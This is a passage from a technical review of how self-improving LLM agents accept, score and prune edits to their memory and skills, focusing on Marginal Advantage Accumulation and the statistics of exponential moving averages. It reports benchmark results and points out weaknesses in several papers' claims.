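The first stage tests each skill separately. A program checks the skill's format, and the agent attempts the 14 checking tasks with and without it. The skill passes if it does not lower the success rate. A model also reviews it for invented facts, unsafe advice and contradictions with existing skills.

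The second stage tests skills together. It adds whichever candidate raises the agent's success rate on the 14 tasks the most, then repeats this with the remaining candidates until none helps. Each success rate is averaged over three attempts at every task.

With this check, the agent's score rose every round and reached 72%, 10 points above the best accept-all score. The agent had about a fifth as many skills as the final accept-all pool. Without the individual replay, the score reached only 62%. Without the second stage, the pool grew from 37 skills to 58 and the score fell to 64%. The researchers attribute this fall to joint contamination, but some of the 21 extra skills may have been harmful by themselves and passed the first stage by luck.

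Luck matters because the second stage uses only 14 tasks. With three attempts at each, one extra success in the 42 attempts raises the score by 2.4 points, the smallest gain the stage can measure. If all 37 skills in the final pool passed that test, their measured gains add up to at least 88 points. The agent is unlikely to have improved that much, so some of the skills probably got in through lucky replays.

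The 72% also comes from the 50 tasks that produced the skills. On the 25 test tasks, the agent solved 44% with the checked skills and 32% with the handwritten ones, a difference of three tasks. Four other models using the same checked skills gained 8 to 16 points, or two to four tasks each. Shang and colleagues give no test score for the accept-all pool, so it is unclear from the test results whether the check caused the improvement.

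The researchers compared the two pools on 200 simpler tasks, each asking for a single terminal command. The agent solved 57.5% with the handwritten skills, 65.5% with the accept-all pool and 69.0% with the checked pool. The unchecked skills were therefore still useful on new tasks, even after the decline they call contamination.

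## How can contradictory evidence about an edit be made to cancel?

Testing a skill by rerunning the agent takes a lot of compute, and a bad skill can still pass by luck. Another approach is to delay each proposed edit until evidence about it has been collected from several batches of stored trajectories. If the edit looked good in one batch by luck, it should look worse in others, and the positive and negative evidence should cancel.

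Yang and colleagues, the Alibaba team that recorded the microwave rule, built Marginal Advantage Accumulation (MAA) on this idea in June 2026. Their example is an agent that writes code for scientific charts and keeps leaving the axes unlabeled. A model proposes an edit telling the agent to add axis labels at the end of all plotting code. The edit helps in a batch of ordinary two-dimensional charts, but the same commands cause rendering errors in a batch of heatmaps or 3D plots. A system that judges the edit on a single batch will accept or reject it depending on which batch came first.

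Contradictory evidence from different batches can cancel only if the system recognises an edit when a model proposes it again in other words, and scores it on a scale that is comparable across batches.

### Recognising the same edit

MAA stores memory as a list of items, each with a permanent number. An edit either adds an item after an existing one or modifies an item, which includes deleting it. MAA treats two proposals as the same edit if they are of the same type, apply to the same position and have similar content. To compare content, MAA uses an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The content counts as similar if the cosine similarity is at least 0.85.

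In an ALFWorld run, one edit was an instruction to move on to the next most likely container if the current one did not hold the target. The model proposed it again in three other wordings, with similarities of 0.91, 0.86 and 0.87, and MAA merged all three into the original. At a threshold of 0.90, it would have missed two of them. MAA merged 12.4% of new proposals at a threshold of 0.90, 15.7% at 0.85 and 19.2% at 0.80, but at 0.80 it began to merge edits with different aims.

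MAA rescores every waiting edit on every batch, whether or not a model proposes it again, so some of the wordings might have reached the threshold for selection without merging, although Yang and colleagues write that none would have. Merging does stop duplicates from filling the list of waiting edits, and it lets evidence about the original edit count toward a reworded proposal.

Requiring edits to share the same position can also prevent MAA from combining related evidence. In one of the team's examples, an edit replaced item 12 with advice to look around the sink first for the cloth in cleaning tasks. Its scores alternated between positive and negative, and MAA dropped it. In another example, an edit added nearly the same advice after item 3. Its average score stayed positive, and MAA kept it. The two edits may have come from different runs, and the first also removed whatever item 12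 had contained. But even in a single run, MAA would never have combined the evidence about them, because their positions differed.

MAA might also count an objection to a rule as another vote for it. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that text encoders often give a sentence and its negation a high cosine similarity, so this could happen if a model proposed not to check the microwave first, at the same position as the original rule. Yang and colleagues describe no such case, and the newer embedding model they use may handle negation better.

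### Scoring edits on a comparable scale

MAA asks a model to estimate, from 0 to 100, how well a memory $M$ would support the agent on a batch of tasks $B$. Call this estimate $u(M, B)$. The value of edit $i$ is the estimate for the memory with the edit, $M_i$, minus the estimate for the memory without it:

$$\delta_i = u(M_i, B) - u(M, B)$$

Suppose the model rates the current memory at 80 for an easy batch and 40 for a hard one, and an edit adds 3 points to each rating. The new ratings of 83 and 43 mostly reflect batch difficulty, but subtracting the current memory's rating gives +3 for both batches. Subtraction works less well if difficulty also changes the size of the edit's effect, for example because a rating near 100 leaves little room for improvement.

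The model rates the current memory and the edited versions in one prompt, in random order. The prompt presents all versions as equals and asks for independent ratings. A separate model call proposes the edits, so the reasons for proposing them can't affect the ratings.

All of this uses trajectories that the agent produced beforehand with its starting memory. The rating is a prediction of how an edited memory would perform, and the agent does not attempt the tasks again to check the prediction.

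### One round of updating

Each round has six steps:

1. MAA draws a batch of stored trajectories.
2. A model reads the batch and the current memory, and proposes edits. MAA merges them with matching edits in a waiting pool or adds them as new candidates.
3. A second model call rates the current memory and each version with one candidate edit applied, which gives every candidate a new $\delta$.
4. MAA updates each candidate's exponential moving average, a running average that gives more weight to recent scores.
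5. It ranks the candidates by this average and applies the best ones whose average is above zero.
6. It drops candidates that have been in the pool for ten rounds, unless it has just selected them.

In step 4, MAA keeps 90% of an edit's old average and adds 10% of its newest score. The 0.9 is a fixed setting called $\beta$. After the edit's $n$th score, $\delta_n$, the average is

$$m_n = 0.9\,m_{n-1} + 0.1\,\delta_n$$

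The average starts at zero, so its first few values are too close to zero. MAA corrects this by dividing $m_n$ by $1 - 0.9^n$, and it ranks the edits by the corrected average.

MAA's limit on edits per round starts at about 40% of the number of items in memory and falls to 10%, but it is always between one and eight. With 15 items, it falls from five edits to one.

The pool holds at most 20 candidates, and MAA also removes any whose average score falls below −50. In the published examples, no single score is lower than −10, so the score threshold would rarely remove anything. Most unsuccessful edits probably stay in the pool until they reach the age limit.

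Each rating covers one edit. If MAA applies several edits in the same round, it resolves conflicts only between those that change the same item or add equivalent text. It can therefore apply two edits that help separately but clash when combined, a problem Shang and colleagues call joint contamination.

### Three edits from ALFWorld

Yang and colleagues list the scores of three edits from ALFWorld training. They class the container rule as stably effective, the microwave rule as a spurious correlation, and the edit about the sink and the cloth as scene-specific. The table gives each score followed by the corrected average, calculated from the listed scores.

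| Update | Container rule | Microwave rule | Sink rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 → 6.0 | +7 → 7.0 | +5 → 5.0 |
| 2 | +12 → 9.2 | +4 → 5.4 | −8 → −1.8 |
| 3 | +7 → 8.4 | −3 → 2.3 | +11 → 2.9 |
| 4 | +14 → 10.0 | +2 → 2.2 | −6 → 0.3 |
| 5 | | −8 → −0.3 | +4 → 1.2 |
| 6 | | −5 → −1.3 | −10 → −1.2 |
| 7 | | −2 → −1.4 | +6 → 0.2 |
| 8 | | −6 → −2.2 | −4 → −0.5 |
| 9 | | +1 → −1.7 | +2 → −0.1 |
| 10 | | −4 → −2.1 | −7 → −1.2 |

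The container rule reaches +10 after four updates, and MAA writes it into memory. The sink rule ends at −1.2 and expires. Both figures match the published ones.

The microwave rule starts at +7.0 and turns negative at the fifth update. After ten updates, its value calculated from the listed scores is −2.05, but Yang and colleagues report −0.7. The plain average of the ten scores, −1.4, doesn't explain the discrepancy either. The error doesn't affect the decision, because MAA would reject the rule at either value.

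An edit can also be useful in some cases even if its scores average near zero. The sink rule's best score was +11 and its worst was −10, so it may have helped with some cleaning tasks and hurt on others. MAA can only keep such an edit or let it expire. Narrowing the rule, as Tang and colleagues did with their calendar lesson, might have kept the benefit, but a model would have to propose the narrower version as a new edit.

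### An edit can enter after one good score

MAA's published procedure does not require evidence to build up before the memory changes, although the examples suggest that it waits. Any edit with a positive corrected average is eligible, and after the first score that average equals the score itself. An edit with one score of +7 therefore ranks equally with an edit that has averaged +7 over ten batches.

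The correction causes this lack of caution. Without it, the microwave rule would have had a value of 0.7 after its first score, compared with 3.4 for the container rule after four. The correction raised the microwave rule's first value to 7.0, higher than the container rule's first value of 6.0.

Yang and colleagues contrast MAA with a simpler version of their system that makes the same two model calls but carries no scores forward. It applies the edits with the best positive scores on the current batch. They report that this version accepted the microwave rule at the first batch, while in MAA the rule expired after ten rounds. But under the published procedure, MAA could have applied the rule in any of the first four rounds, when its average was positive. Either enough other candidates ranked higher each time to keep the rule out until enough negative evidence arrived, or the code contains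 a safeguard that the paper does not describe.

If MAA had applied the rule, the later evidence could not have cancelled it. The next comparison would have been between two memories that both contained the rule, so the expected difference would have been about zero, apart from any effect of stating the rule twice. The scores of −8 and −5 that counted against the edit while it waited would never have been recorded. A first score of +7 followed by nine zeros gives an average of about +0.4, not a negative one.

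The procedure does not automatically remove an applied edit. A model can propose deleting the item, but MAA treats the deletion as a new edit with its own average. The model also has little reason to propose a deletion, because the agent produced all the trajectories before the edit existed, so none of them can show the agent failing because it followed the bad rule.

MAA can undo applied edits in bulk. After each epoch (a fixed number of rounds), the agent attempts 100 validation tasks with the current memory. At the end, MAA returns the version of the memory that scored highest. This can discard a harmful edit, but only along with every other change made since that version.

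A rejected edit can return with no record of its earlier failures, because MAA deletes a candidate's average when the candidate expires. The edit could then enter the memory after one good score.

### How often is the model's verdict right?

Evidence cancels usefully only if the model's ratings tend to point in the right direction. Yang and colleagues tested this on a separate set of tasks, with Qwen3.7-Max as both the agent and the rater of edits. They compared the sign of each $\delta$ with whether the agent actually did better or worse with the edit than without it. They also shuffled the candidates and varied the context length to see whether the sign stayed the same.

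| Benchmark | Sign matched the real effect | Sign stayed the same when rescored |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 61.5% | 91.2% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 69.3% | 88.7% |
| ALFWorld | 72.1% | 95.1% |
| HotpotQA | 73.8% | 93.6% |

ScienceAgentBench contains scientific programming tasks, and SpreadsheetBench contains spreadsheet problems. On all four benchmarks, the ratings beat the 50% expected from guessing. They may be more accurate than the table suggests, because a single edit usually has a small effect, so its measured direction is sometimes wrong by chance.

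On ScienceAgentBench, the model gave the same sign 91.2% of the time but was right only 61.5% of the time. Most of its errors therefore persisted when the order of the candidates or the length of the context changed. Averaging across batches removes errors that vary from batch to batch, but if the model misjudges an edit in the same way every time, the average will also be wrong.

Yang and colleagues argue that even if the ratings fail completely, MAA will do no worse than the version without averages. That is plausible if the ratings become random noise, but it may not hold if the model consistently favours a harmful kind of edit, because repeated wrong verdicts can push such an edit to the top of the ranking.

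ACE's harmful rule about always giving an answer never received a harmful label, so there was no contradictory evidence to cancel. Across 81 groups of lessons, Pham and colleagues found that ACE's labels had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the lessons' measured effects. When they kept only the lessons with favourable labels, the playbook was still harmful in three of the four settings where the full playbook had been harmful.

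MAA's ratings may be more accurate than these labels, because its rating model, unlike ACE's, compares the memory with and without each edit. But even if the ratings are accurate overall, the model could still be wrong nearly every time about particular kinds of edit.

### Scores in 16 settings

Yang and colleagues tested MAA on four benchmarks with each of four models: Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.6-Flash, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They ran every setting five times. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over the four models.

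| Method | ScienceAgentBench | ALFWorld | SpreadsheetBench | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 17.7 | 78.2 | 38.2 | 67.5 |
| Lessons written in one pass | 21.9 | 81.0 | 43.3 | 70.4 |
| MAA without averages | 23.9 | 82.8 | 47.4 | 70.9 |
| Trace2Skill | 23.4 | 83.2 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| SkillOpt | 27.1 | 85.8 | 52.6 | 73.6 |
| MAA | 26.5 | 87.2 | 54.2 | 74.2 |

MAA scored highest in 14 of the 16 settings. SkillOpt, which tests its edits on fresh attempts, beat it on ScienceAgentBench with the two weaker models. Yang and colleagues suggest that weaker models produce noisier trajectories, which makes the ratings less accurate, but they measured the ratings' accuracy only with Qwen3.7-Max.

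MAA leads SkillOpt by only 0.8 points on average. Judging by the spread between runs, only one of its 14 leads is more than twice its standard error. The result also depends on SkillOpt's scores in this comparison, which were 87.5% on ALFWorld and 56.8% on SpreadsheetBench with GPT-5.4. In the original SkillOpt experiments, Yang and colleagues reported 91.0% and 62.5% with the same model, which is also higher than MAA's 88.4% and 58.5%. The two experiments used different data splits, so these scores are not directly comparable, but they leave it uncertain which method is better.

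The lead over the version without averages is much clearer, averaging 4.3 points and appearing in every setting. Yang and colleagues' figures do not show the lead growing with task complexity, as they claim it does. It was largest with all four models on SpreadsheetBench, which they rate as medium in complexity. On ScienceAgentBench, which they rate as the most complex, it was smallest with three of the models and tied for smallest with GPT-5.4.

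To find out which parts of MAA mattered, the team changed the signal it averages. These are the scores with Qwen3.7-Max:

| Signal | ScienceAgentBench | ALFWorld | SpreadsheetBench | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current batch only, no average | 28.4 | 85.2 | 51.4 | 74.5 |
| Average of raw ratings | 28.9 | 86.3 | 53.8 | 75.1 |
| Average of the sign of each difference | 29.3 | 87.8 | 57.2 | 76.1 |
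| Average of the differences (MAA) | 30.7 | 89.4 | 58.5 | 77.2 |

The second and fourth rows differ only in whether MAA subtracts the rating of the current memory. Subtracting it added 1.8 to 4.7 points. Part of this gain may come from being able to reject edits. Raw ratings run from 0 to 100, so their average is almost always above zero, and a rule that applies only edits with a positive average would reject almost no edits.

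Using the size of each difference as well as its sign added 1.1 to 1.6 points. All four comparisons showed a gain, but each gain is within the range of chance. Gains this small are consistent with the sizes being unreliable. When the team rescored the same edits, the correlation between the first and second differences was only 0.62 to 0.78.

### What does MAA save?

For one training run on ALFWorld with Qwen3.7-Max, MAA used about 8.5 million tokens, cost about $30 and took 145 minutes. SkillOpt used about 33.3 million tokens, cost about $120 and took 750 to 830 minutes. Most of the difference comes from the roughly 12,800 attempts that SkillOpt had the agent make.

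MAA's count of zero attempts covers only the optimisation. The agent had already made 500 attempts to produce the trajectories. An eight-epoch run, including a first check of the starting memory, needs another 900 attempts for validation. MAA still needs far fewer attempts than SkillOpt when these 1,400 are included.

The reported token saving may be too low. If SkillOpt used 33.3 million tokens for 12,800 attempts, each attempt averaged at most about 2,600 tokens, which is very little for a task that can last 50 steps. In the original SkillOpt paper, an ALFWorld run with GPT-5.5 used 59.3 million tokens and ended with two accepted edits.

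MAA is most useful when running the agent takes a lot of resources or has side effects, as with real customers or long scientific programs. When attempts take few resources and can be repeated, Yang and colleagues suggest real validation scores may be the simpler choice.

### Did updating without averages get worse?

Yang and colleagues set out to test whether the version without averages deteriorates over long training as harmful edits pile up, but their results do not show that it does. That version beat the no-memory baseline in all 16 settings, by 3.3 to 9.6 points, and gained more than half as much as MAA did. In 15 settings, it also beat lessons written in one pass. In the ARC-AGI experiments, by contrast, GPT-5.4 did worse with repeated updates than with a single pass.

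The paper reports that MAA pulls ahead in the third or fourth epoch and levels off after about 6 epochs on HotpotQA, 8 on ALFWorld and SpreadsheetBench, and 12 on ScienceAgentBench. It describes a gap between the two versions but no decline in the weaker one. The gap could arise simply because MAA chooses better edits.

The experiment could easily have missed a decline in the final scores. On three of the benchmarks, both versions returned the memory with the best validation score, so any later damage would not show up in those scores. Training also stopped if the validation score did not improve for a set number of epochs.

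ScienceAgentBench had no validation set, and training there ran for a fixed number of epochs, so a late collapse would have been more likely to show in the results. The version without averages still finished 4.7 to 7.0 points above the no-memory baseline, so it kept some of its gains, though it may have fallen from an earlier peak.

This version applied an edit only if a model predicted an improvement on the current batch, and it limited the number of edits per round. An agent that accepts every well-formed edit might do worse.

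Using stored trajectories also ruled out one of the main ways errors could compound, because the agent's experience stayed the same however bad the memory became. A wrong rule could still influence later edits, since the proposing model read the current memory, but it could not produce misleading new trajectories.

The same feature limits how far MAA can be trusted in long use. As the memory changes, the old trajectories become a less reliable guide to how the agent would behave with it. Yang and colleagues suggest collecting new ones if the scores become unusually variable. The new trajectories would reflect the agent's current rules, good and bad, and the team has not tested whether MAA would still work well with such trajectories.

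### Evidence about edits already in use

To cancel a bad edit after it has entered memory, a system must keep collecting evidence about it. Some systems already do this by giving each stored item a running average of the rewards the agent earns when it uses the item. *RoMeRL* (2026) gives the usual rule:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

Here $Q$ is the item's score, $r$ is the reward on the latest task and $\alpha$ sets how fast the score changes. The score is an exponential moving average of real outcomes. Because the update subtracts no baseline, a useless lesson that the agent retrieves only on easy tasks will score well, and a helpful lesson for hard tasks may score badly.

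*Leto* (2026) describes a similar system that gives each new memory a score for its predicted usefulness and revises the score after each use. User confirmations raise the score, and corrections lower it. If the score falls below a threshold, the agent no longer sees the memory, but the record stays in storage, so later feedback can change its priority and reverse an earlier decision. However, the score does not separate the memory's effect from other influences on the outcome.

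*RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies MAA's subtraction to real outcomes. Its agent stores facts about a user, such as a home city, which may go out of date without warning. After the user gives feedback on an answer, the system generates a second answer without the stored fact and scores it against the same feedback. The difference in scores shows whether the fact helped, regardless of how hard the question was.

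When a second answer is impractical, the system can occasionally withhold the fact at random. Let $p$ be the probability of using the fact and $u$ the score of the answer. The estimated benefit is $u/p$ if the agent used the fact and $-u/(1-p)$ if it did not. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. For example, if the agent uses a fact 95% of the time and a correct answer scores $u = 1$, a correct answer with the fact counts as about +1.05 and one without it counts as −20.

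Kang and colleagues rely on the most recent outcome for a single fact instead of averaging all of them, because older outcomes may date from before the fact changed. This suits a home address, which is either current or out of date, but would suit a lesson like the sink rule less well, since the rule can help on one task and hurt on the next without having changed.

They also consider whether evidence against one fact should count against others. If a user moves to another country, many stored facts may become wrong at once. Their system normally judges each fact separately. It switches to a pooled verdict, based on the last 32 outcomes for all facts, when that verdict would have worked better in the last eight cases. In the main tests, the system beat the better of the two fixed rules by 5.2 to 7.3 points on questions where the rules disagreed, and by about 2 points over all questions.

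A stricter design requires support from later tasks before a lesson can enter lasting memory. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes StepLearn, a system that draws lessons from single actions. Each lesson states when it applies, what to do and what should happen as a result. The agent can use the lesson for the rest of the current task, but a second copy goes into a hidden list of candidates.

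On later tasks, StepLearn waits until the agent happens to take an action of the kind the lesson describes. It records the lesson's prediction before the action and checks the result afterwards. The task that produced the lesson does not count, and each later task can supply only one verdict for or against it. If $n$ tasks have given a verdict and $n^+$ of them supported the lesson, it enters lasting memory when

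$$n^+ \ge m \quad \text{and} \quad n^+ \ge \rho\, n$$

where $m$ is the required number of supporting tasks and $\rho$ the required share. Contradictory evidence counts through the second condition. It continues to count after the lesson is in use and can remove it.

The agent does not see the candidate during these checks, so the checks test whether the prediction is true, not whether the advice helps. For example, a lesson may correctly predict that opening a drawer reveals its contents and still lead the agent to open the wrong drawer.

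Over five rounds of the same 134 ALFWorld tasks, GPT-5-mini averaged 84.0% with StepLearn, 71.3% with the best rival method and 21.6% without learning across tasks. Because the tasks repeat, a lesson can gain support from a later attempt at the task that produced it. Zhao and colleagues credit learning after single actions, immediate use and keeping memory between tasks in their summary of which parts of the system mattered, but they do not mention the checks there, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from them.

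StepLearn also keeps a record of each lesson it removes, which prevents the same lesson from returning immediately. MAA, by contrast, would let an expired edit return with a clean record.

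## How much error can an exponential moving average remove?

MAA and several similar systems use an exponential moving average (EMA) of scores to decide what to keep in memory. At MAA's setting, β = 0.9, the EMA can remove about as much random error as a plain average of 19 scores, however long it runs. It can't remove an error that all the scores share.

### How many scores is the average worth?

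After $n$ scores, MAA's corrected average gives the $i$th score this weight:

$$w_i = \frac{(1-\beta)\,\beta^{\,n-i}}{1-\beta^n}$$

The weights add up to 1, and at β = 0.9 each is 10% smaller than the next newer one. Suppose the scores have independent errors, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The error of the EMA then has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2$, while the error of a plain average of $N$ scores has variance $\sigma^2/N$. Setting these equal gives the number of equally weighted scores that would be as reliable as the EMA:

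$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{1-\beta^n}{1+\beta^n}$$

After ten updates at β = 0.9, the moving average reduces random error as much as a plain average of 9.2 independent scores. After fifty updates, the equivalent is 18.8 scores, and it never exceeds 19. Each score loses half its weight every 6.6 updates, so new scores eventually only replace the weight that older ones have lost.

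Yang and colleagues, who built MAA, describe β = 0.9 as a window of about ten steps. That is roughly how long a score keeps a substantial weight (35% of the newest score's weight after ten updates), but the moving average can eventually remove nearly as much noise as a plain average of 19 scores. MAA's averages rarely reach that limit because it drops most candidates after ten rounds. Over ten rounds, the moving average removes as much noise as a plain average of 9.2 scores, so using a plain average of all 10 instead would make almost no difference.

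### How often is the sign right?

MAA applies an edit only if its average is above zero, so the sign matters most. Suppose a judge scores each edit +1 or −1 and is right with probability $0.5 + \alpha$. For a good edit, each score has a mean of $2\alpha$ and a variance of $1 - 4\alpha^2$. If the errors are independent, the chance that the average has the right sign is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2\alpha\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}{\sqrt{1-4\alpha^2}}\right)$$

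where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this formula to the lowest and highest accuracies that Yang and colleagues measured for MAA's judge, 61.5% and 73.8%. The results are calculations, not measurements, and may be off by a point or two.

| Updates | 61.5% judge, EMA | 61.5% judge, plain average | 73.8% judge, EMA | 73.8% judge, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
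| 10 | 76% | 77% | 95% | 96% |
| 20 | 82% | 85% | 98% | 99% |
| 50 | 85% | 95% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 85% | 99% | 99% | over 99.9% |

With the weaker judge, the EMA has the wrong sign about 15% of the time, however much evidence it receives. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' claim that the sign of the EMA converges exponentially to the true direction whenever $\alpha$ is positive. The claim is true of a plain average, whose chance of a wrong sign is at most $e^{-2\alpha^2 n}$. With a fixed β, the EMA's expected value converges, but the noise around it never disappears.

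Their own simulation supports this. For judges that are right 68.3% to 73.8% of the time, the EMA needs 7 to 14 updates to have the right sign with 90% probability, while the formula gives 6 to 12. For the 61.5% judge, they report only that it needs more than ten updates. By the formula, no number of updates would be enough, because reaching 90% would take the equivalent of averaging 29 scores, more than this EMA can average.

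Yang and colleagues suggest that real scores do better than the simulation because they vary in size. That could be true if the judge's larger scores are also its more reliable ones. As evidence, Yang and colleagues cite MAA's 2.3-point lead over the version without averages on ScienceAgentBench, where the judge was weakest. But that lead is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

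The table also assumes that the system waits before deciding, but MAA checks its averages every round, so a harmful edit has several chances to qualify. With the 61.5% judge, a harmful edit has a 38.5% chance of a positive first score. If its first score is −1 and its second is +1, the average is slightly positive because the newer score counts for more. About 62% of harmful edits would therefore become eligible for memory within their first two rounds. With the 73.8% judge, the figure is 46%. Competition from better edits would keep some of them out, but requiring a minimum number of scores would be more dependable.

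### Errors that all the scores share

Averaging helps much less when the judge makes the same mistake in every batch. If the errors of any two scores have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

Averaging more scores shrinks the second term but not the first. With a correlation of only 0.2, an EMA at its limit of 19 scores reduces error about as much as averaging four independent scores. By the same approximation, the weaker judge's long-run chance of getting the sign right falls from 85% to 68%, and the stronger judge's falls from 99% to 86%.

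Nobody has measured this correlation for MAA. Yang and colleagues rescored each edit on the same batch and found that the judge's signs rarely changed, but this test doesn't measure how often the judge repeats a mistake on a new batch.

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* suggests that errors will be somewhat correlated. It finds that agents grading their own stored answers score the wrong ones too high. More capable graders were more accurate, but their errors still correlated with the original ones. Using a model from a different family or a panel of judges did not remove the correlation either. The paper concludes that a second grader is useful only if its scores track the truth and its errors are unrelated to those already in memory. Running code or looking up a fact is more likely to keep the errors unrelated than asking another model.

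The paper then tested a correction that lowers a memory's score when an independent signal indicates that the score is too high. On BIRD, a benchmark of questions that an agent answers by writing database queries, the agent scored 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% with corrected scores. Inflated scores therefore removed much of the benefit of memory on this test, but the agent still scored higher than it did without memory.

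Averaging does harm when the judge is wrong more often than right. Suppose it misjudges one kind of edit 60% of the time. A single score then has the right sign in 40% of cases, the average of ten updates in 27%, and the long-run average in 19%.

Real outcomes can also be consistently misleading. In *When to Forget*, Simsek (2026) simulated memories with known usefulness and scored each by how often the agent succeeded when it retrieved that memory. When difficult tasks distorted the results, the scores had a rank correlation of about −0.33 with true usefulness, so better memories tended to score worse. Comparing memories only on hard tasks raised the correlation to about +0.14. More data would not have fixed the original scores, because they accurately measured success rates that task difficulty had distorted.

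### Why not use a larger β?

A larger β reduces the noise but makes the average slower to respond to change. These are the calculated values for four settings:

| β | Worth after 10 updates | Worth in the long run | Updates for a score to lose half its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.4 scores | 5.7 scores | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 scores | 19 scores | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 9.8 scores | 39 scores | 13.5 |
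| 0.99 | 10.0 scores | 199 scores | 69 |

Old scores become outdated because each one measures an edit against the memory at the time. Advice to check the microwave first may be useful until another edit adds the same advice elsewhere. MAA can apply up to eight edits per round, so it seldom scores a candidate against the same memory twice. Yang and colleagues chose an EMA over a plain average for this reason. They rejected the median because it doesn't account for the size of the scores.

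How much β should discount old scores depends on how fast an edit's true value changes. If that value takes a random step with variance $q$ between scores, and each score has noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the setting that gives the smallest long-run error satisfies

$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2}{\beta} = \frac{q}{\sigma^2}$$

By this formula, β = 0.9 is best when the typical step is about a tenth as large as the typical error in one score. If the value never changes, a plain average is best. Yang and colleagues tuned β in a pilot study but did not measure how fast the value of an edit changes. They leave tests of other settings to future work, and their experiments with different signals do not include a plain average. The gains they report are therefore evidence for combining scores across batches, but not for weighting recent scores more heavily.

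Simsek weights all outcomes equally. His method counts the successes and failures for each memory and divides the successes by the total. He proves that this fraction converges to the true success rate of tasks on which the agent retrieves the memory. The proof requires that this rate stays constant and that the agent never stops retrieving the memory. In an idealised simulation with 100 memories, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with true usefulness after 10,000 tasks, or about 800 uses of each memory.

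The two counts also show how much evidence there is, which an EMA alone does not. A memory with 80 successes and 20 failures has the same success rate as one with 8 and 2, but the first rate is much more certain.

An equally weighted average adapts slowly, though. If a memory has succeeded 100 times and then stops working, its success rate falls to 50% only after 100 failures. An EMA with β = 0.9 falls below 50% after seven failures.

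### MemRL's stability result

*MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that an EMA of rewards is stable under certain conditions. Its agent stores past experiences, each with a utility score $Q$ that starts at zero. For a new task, the agent finds similar experiences and ranks them by a mix of similarity and utility. After the task, it moves the utility of every experience it used 30% of the way towards the reward (β = 0.7).

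The proof concerns one experience used repeatedly on one task. It assumes that the model and the grading never change, that tasks come from a fixed distribution, and that the agent uses the experience on this task infinitely often. If $\bar r$ is the true average reward, then after $t$ updates

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_t] - \bar r = \beta^t\,(Q_0 - \bar r)$$

The expected error shrinks by 30% with each update, leaving less than 3% of it after ten. The variance settles at no more than

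$$\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2$$

This is the same noise floor as in MAA, but higher, because an average with β = 0.7 is never more precise than a plain mean of 5.7 scores. Suppose an experience leads to success half the time, and the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure. Its true utility is zero, but its stored utility will typically be off by about 0.42, which makes it look like an experience that succeeds 29% or 71% of the time.

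The proof's assumptions also weaken the case for an EMA. If nothing changes, as the proof assumes, a plain average would eventually remove the noise, while an EMA with β = 0.7 would always leave some. Such a low β makes more sense for a changing agent, which the proof does not cover.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the whole system converges and that this prevents forgetting, but the agent keeps adding experiences, and noise in the utilities keeps changing their ranking. Their results show that forgetting was reduced but not eliminated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the agent solved 60.6% of questions at least once in ten passes but only 57.0% on the last pass. Some of the difference is probably due to chance. On average, 4.1% of its failures were on questions it had solved before, compared with 5.1% for the rival system Memp.

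Across five sets of tasks, the system's success rate on the final pass averaged 77.2%, compared with 73.6% for Memp and 63.1% without memory. Utility also predicted success well. The agent succeeded 21.5% of the time when it used experiences from the lowest utility group, compared with 88.1% for the highest. But the agent repeated the same tasks, so an experience could have a high utility just because it matched easy tasks.

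The proof guarantees only that utilities approach the average reward the grader gives. If the grader passes wrong answers, the utilities approach the wrong values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that high scores from false feedback can quickly become fixed and spread bad behaviour. They also note that when the agent uses several experiences at once, it can't tell which one deserved the reward.

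An experience also keeps its utility when other memories derived from it fail. *MemQ* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of EMA utilities, which change only when the agent retrieves the memory itself for a task. It therefore records which memories contributed to each new one and passes part of the later reward back to them, with less going to more distant ancestors. This matters for compounding errors because a lesson may do most of its harm through the lessons derived from it.

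### AECG's promotion rule

A system can guard against thin evidence by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AECG*, do this for teams of agents that turn records of past procedures into reusable skills. For each record, the system counts successes $n^+$ and failures $n^-$, and keeps an EMA of the outcomes, $E$, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. It combines them into two numbers:

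$$A = 1 + n^+E, \qquad B = 1 + n^-(2-E)$$

These define a beta distribution, a standard description of uncertainty about a success rate. The record's readiness is the distribution's mean minus its standard deviation. The system turns the record into a skill if its readiness is more than 0.05 above the average for comparable records.

For example, a record with eight successes and two failures has a readiness of 0.59 if the failures are old and $E$ is 0.9, but 0.45 if they are recent and $E$ is 0.6. A record with one success and no failures scores only 0.43, even if $E$ is 1. Under MAA's rule, by contrast, a single good score can rank as highly as a long run of them. A weakness of AECG's rule is that it compares records only with each other, so the best one can become a skill even if they are all poor.

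Once a skill is in use, AECG tracks it with two averages. The slow one weights all evidence equally, and the fast one reduces the weight of old evidence by 10% at each update. If the fast average is well below the slow one, which suggests that the skill has stopped working, the system sends it for review. Tian and colleagues chose the 10% discount after testing windows of 5, 10 and 20 observations on separate tasks.

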